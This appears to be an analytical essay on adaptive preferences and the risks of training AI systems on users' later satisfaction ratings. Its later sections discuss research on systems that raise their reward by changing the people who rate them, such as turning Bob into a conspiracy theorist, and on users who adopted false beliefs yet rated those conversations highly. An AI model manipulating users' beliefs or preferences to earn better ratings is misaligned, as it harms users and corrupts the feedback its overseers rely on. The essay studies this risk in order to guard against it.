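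The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point with a 1944 health survey taken after the Great Bengal Famine. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) reports that 48.5% of widowers called their health "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of widows. The widows were more often malnourished, but they were used to giving up food for their families and expected less. A health service that relied on these ratings would have given priority to the widowers.

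In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) concludes that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She accepts some adjustment of preferences, since an adult who has given up hope of becoming the world's best basketball player is usually better off for it. In her view, a preference's content makes it suspect. She describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years with a husband who beat her.

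Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, points out that Vasanti never came to prefer the abuse. She thought it was painful and bad but something women have to put up with, which Breakey calls resignation. The fox instead has a false belief about the grapes. Someone else might stop wanting grapes without believing anything false about them, and be happier. All three might say in a survey that they are satisfied, so a developer should also ask what people believe about the alternative and whether they would take it if they could.

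### Telling adaptation from learning

Elster's test is how the preference formed. Adaptation happens without the person noticing, while a Stoic who trains himself to want less knows what he is doing. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees that adaptation undermines autonomy because the influence is hidden. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn hasn't shown anything wrong with preferences formed this way. The example of the basketball player supports Bruckner, since people often give up childhood dreams without noticing and are no worse off. The test is also hard to use in a survey, because people can't report a process they are unaware of.

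Another test is to make the option available again. Breakey notes that the preferences in Elster's examples are quickly reversible. If a man has sneered for years at a promotion he couldn't get, and his boss then offers it to him, he will admit that he always wanted it. If he had instead learned that he hates managing people, he would turn it down. A developer could look at what users do when their employer offers shorter hours, which is better evidence than their answers to a hypothetical question.

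The most practical test for adaptation is probably whether a person takes a missed option when it becomes available again, but this detects only shallow adaptation. A person who has gone without something for thirty years may refuse it because she has built a life around its absence, or because she no longer thinks she is entitled to it. The test also can't be used for the many options that never become available again.

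The third test is whether the person endorses how she came to have the preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, John Christman first proposed that a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to it. In his 2009 defence of adaptive preferences, Donald Bruckner requires less. He counts such a preference as rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, however she acquired it.

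In Breakey's example, Amy's parents hoped to get rich from her talent and forced her to practise tennis relentlessly. Now an adult and free of them, she loves the game. She would presumably have resisted as a child, so she fails Christman's original test, but she passes Bruckner's. Being forbidden to play would be a real loss to her. Later satisfaction can therefore have value even when it grew out of mistreatment.

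Some suspicious preferences pass both tests. Paul Benson describes a successful student who feels bad about her appearance and spends a lot of time and money trying to fix it. She has absorbed the fashion industry's standards so deeply that she probably wouldn't have resisted them even if she had noticed herself absorbing them.

### Who decides that a preference is adaptive?

Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, objects to what Nussbaum's approach implies about disabled people. Nussbaum lists capabilities that a good life requires, including bodily health. If a disabled person lacks one of them and says her life is going well, a defender of the list must either revise it or dismiss her testimony as adaptive. Barnes expects the defender to dismiss the testimony. The reasoning can become circular, because the list is supposed to come from people with reliable preferences,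 and people's preferences count as reliable if they value the items on the list.

A developer who discards positive ratings from people in apparently bad situations risks misjudging their lives. Outsiders often make this mistake, as healthy people did when they guessed the mood of dialysis patients.

According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) rejects the idea that oppressed people generally fail to want what is good for them. Khader thinks they are often choosing sensibly among bad options. For example, a woman may risk HIV, without preferring the risk, because refusing unprotected sex would anger the husband she depends on for income and safety. Khader also warns against mistaking an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one. She still counts some preferences as harmful adaptations if they are inconsistent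 with basic flourishing, formed in bad conditions, and likely to change if people had better conditions and a chance to reflect. The reviewer doubts that Nussbaum and Sen hold the view Khader attributes to them.

*What are Adaptive Preferences?* distinguishes claims about a person's interests from claims about what she is owed, which critics and defenders tend to conflate. A Bengal widow who gives her food to her children may be acting in her own interests, because she cares about them more than herself or will need their support later. Even when her contentment reflects her interests, it can be a bad guide to how much food or medical care she is owed.

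Breakey concludes that it can be wise for one person to stop wanting something, given her circumstances, without this being a reason for someone in other circumstances to stop wanting it. Training on hindsight labels applies one person's verdicts to other people. Suppose a man in a town with one large employer learns to like factory work and gives four stars to the advice to stay. He may be right about his own life, but if the reward model applies his rating to a user in a city with forty employers, it will favor advice to settle for less. The developer can reduce this error by recording which options each person had.

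### Evidence that standards move

People begin adjusting their preferences to an outcome before it happens. In *Sour Grapes Sweet Lemons*, Kay, Jiminez and Jost (2002) gave voters different estimates of who would win the 2000 US presidential election. Both Republicans and Democrats rated a victory by either candidate as more desirable when they had read that it was more likely.

Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz (1999) developed a model of response shift, a change in what a patient's rating of her own health means. Her internal scale may move, she may come to value different things, or she may redefine good health. Suppose a patient rates her energy 6 out of 10 before an illness and 6 again a year later. Researchers then ask her to rate her earlier energy by the standards she uses now, and she says 9. The two original ratings show no change, but by her present standards she has lost three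 points.

This method, the then-test, relies on her memory of how she felt. It also doesn't show which rating should count. If only her use of the scale has changed, the unchanged 6 is misleading. If she now cares less about energy and more about her family, a high rating of her life as a whole may be correct by her new values.

Making a choice may change preferences too. Jack Brehm (1956) had women rate household products such as toasters, choose one of two to keep, and rate them again. They rated the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower. For half a century psychologists took this pattern as evidence that people come to like what they have chosen.

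Keith Chen and Jane Risen (2010) showed that the pattern can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose everyone rates two toasters 5, but the ratings are imprecise. Half the people actually value the first at 5.5 and the second at 4.5, and the other half the reverse. Everyone picks the toaster they prefer. If their second ratings are accurate on average, the chosen toaster averages 5.5 and the rejected one 4.5. The one-point gap appears because the choice revealed what people already preferred.

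Chen and Risen had some people give both ratings before choosing, and still found a gap between the chosen and rejected options. Some later researchers subtract that gap from the one that appears when people choose after the first rating and before the second. Others use designs in which the choice can't reveal a preference people already had. Tali Sharot and colleagues (2010) had people choose between holiday destinations they couldn't see. People still raised their rating of the destination they believed they had chosen, but not if a computer had chosen it. A 2021 meta-analysis by Michal Enisman and colleagues, limited to designs that avoid the problem of existing preferences, found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

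The effect seems real, although most of these experiments involve small choices. By itself it may do little harm to training, because it raises ratings of whatever people chose, whether they moved or stayed. It becomes a bigger problem if the chatbot can affect how firmly people commit. Since people more readily become satisfied with choices they can't undo, a chatbot trained on later satisfaction could learn to recommend resigning at once rather than asking for a trial month.

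### Systems that change the person who rates them

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when a system can alter the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one fixed function R scores every action. Carroll and colleagues let the score also depend on θ, the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. R_θ can therefore give the same action different scores before and after the person changes.

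In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, and as he is now, each one scores −100. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each one +100. If doing nothing scores 0, the totals for showing him a theory in every round are:

| Rounds | Bob rates each round at the time | Bob rates everything at the end | The original Bob rates everything |
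|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | +100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | +200 | −200 |
| 3 | +100 | +300 | −300 |
| 10 | +800 | +1,000 | −1,000 |

With ratings at the time, Bob's initial objection counts against influencing him, so influence beats doing nothing only from the third round. With ratings at the end, influence wins from the first round, because all the ratings come from Bob after he has changed. Suppose the system could instead do something useful for Bob, worth 20 points a round in either state. Over three rounds, serving him would earn 60 points, while changing him would earn 100 by his ratings at the time and 300 by his ratings at the end.

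A hindsight label is a rating given after the fact. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF is already similar, since people rate an answer after reading it, and the answer may have swayed them. If the rating comes a year later, the system has far more time to change the person giving it.

Waiting also has a benefit, because hindsight labels can correct for influence that wears off or that people come to resent. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system that takes later rounds into account learns to avoid clickbait, because clickbait reduces users' trust. But hindsight labels reward influence that lasts. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, for example, some Claude users adopted false beliefs and still rated those conversations highly.

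We can't tell from the numbers alone whether the influence is bad. If the system were introducing Bob to opera, which he hated at first and then loved, the table could be the same. Carroll and colleagues also note that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable.

### Coming to prefer an AI

Two experiments, run in late 2025 and spring 2026, show how easily real preferences about AI can change. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with another participant. They then randomly assigned people to exchange text messages with one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their choice. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the main analysis covered 944 people.

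Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Talking to the AI also affected this choice among people who had asked for a human. Yet they did not find the conversation more empathic or enjoyable than others found talking to a person.

About 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had chosen the AI at the start. The AI group's preferences therefore hardly changed, while the human group's shifted a long way towards people, which suggests that the AI did not win people over. This comparison is rough, because the first choice was about a conversation participants were about to have and the second was about a future one. Some of the shift probably came from learning, since participants found human partners less judgmental, and the AI more supportive, than they had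 expected.

Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the study, participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues, and whether they would choose a human. They could choose both.

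| Topics | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The non-personal group's preferences barely changed, so daily use alone evidently wasn't enough to change them. But the groups already differed at the start (31.6% versus 20.2%), and a gap that large would rarely arise by chance if the groups were of similar size. The researchers had enrolled 2,539 people and excluded or lost more than half, which may have left different kinds of people in each group. They adjusted for initial preferences, but not for every way the groups might differ.

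At the end of the study, people were more likely to say they would choose an AI if ChatGPT had more often validated their feelings or expressed affection. People who were already warming to ChatGPT may have drawn out such replies. But if the replies made people more likely to choose an AI, a chatbot trained on answers to "Would you talk to an AI about this again?" could learn to produce more of them. The study measured what people said they would choose, not whom they later turned to or whether they were better off.

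### Guarding against manufactured satisfaction

The simplest safeguard is to record what people want before the system has had much chance to influence them, and to judge the outcome by those goals. Bob's original objection would then count in every round. But Carroll and colleagues show that this can hold people to the preferences they started with. If a man endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he begins therapy with a chatbot, a chatbot that serves his recorded preferences will encourage those patterns. Similarly, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system records his goals, the system will keep him believing in conspiracy theories.

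Recorded goals don't even prevent the system from changing people. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him to become a poet, although he will hate being one.

A developer could also ask about the change itself: "You used to care more about free evenings. Are you glad that this changed?" This would identify people who resent the change, and their reasons may help to separate learning from pressure. It would miss Bob, who is delighted because he believes he has seen through the official story, and it might miss Benson's student, who could approve too. Bob's approval is a product of the influence it is supposed to justify, and consent after the fact has the same problem.

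Comparing users with people who haven't used the system can reveal influence that nobody has noticed. If a developer randomly gives half of a group access to a career chatbot, and a year later that half cares less about free time than the other half, the chatbot probably caused the difference. One objective that Carroll and colleagues examine goes further and scores the system by what people would have wanted without it. The system then gets no credit for good changes, such as when a tutor gets a student to enjoy mathematics.

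The comparison also has limits. If the chatbot makes some users more ambitious and as many others less so, the averages may not change. If both groups have adapted to the same bad job market, they will look equally content. As more people use chatbots, those who never have will become harder to find and less typical.

The most protective safeguard gives the earlier self a veto. Carroll and colleagues call a system's behaviour unambiguously desirable if, in every state of mind θ that the person could reach,

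expected score of the system's behaviour under R_θ ≥ expected score of doing nothing under R_θ.

If any of a person's possible selves can veto an action, Bob's original self would block the conspiracy theories, but doing nothing may be the only behaviour that no self would block. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. A strict veto would keep her from giving in to a craving, but it would also stop her from acting on a reasonable decision that she had been too hard on herself.

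A developer could instead weight the two selves, as Pettigrew proposes. If the original Bob has weight w, each conspiracy theory scores

−100w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 200w,

which is negative if w is above one half. However, this protection depends on how satisfied the system can make him. If the new Bob scored each theory +1,000, the earlier Bob would need a weight above 0.91 to prevail. The developer could cap the later scores, but the cap would also apply to people whose lives really had improved that much.
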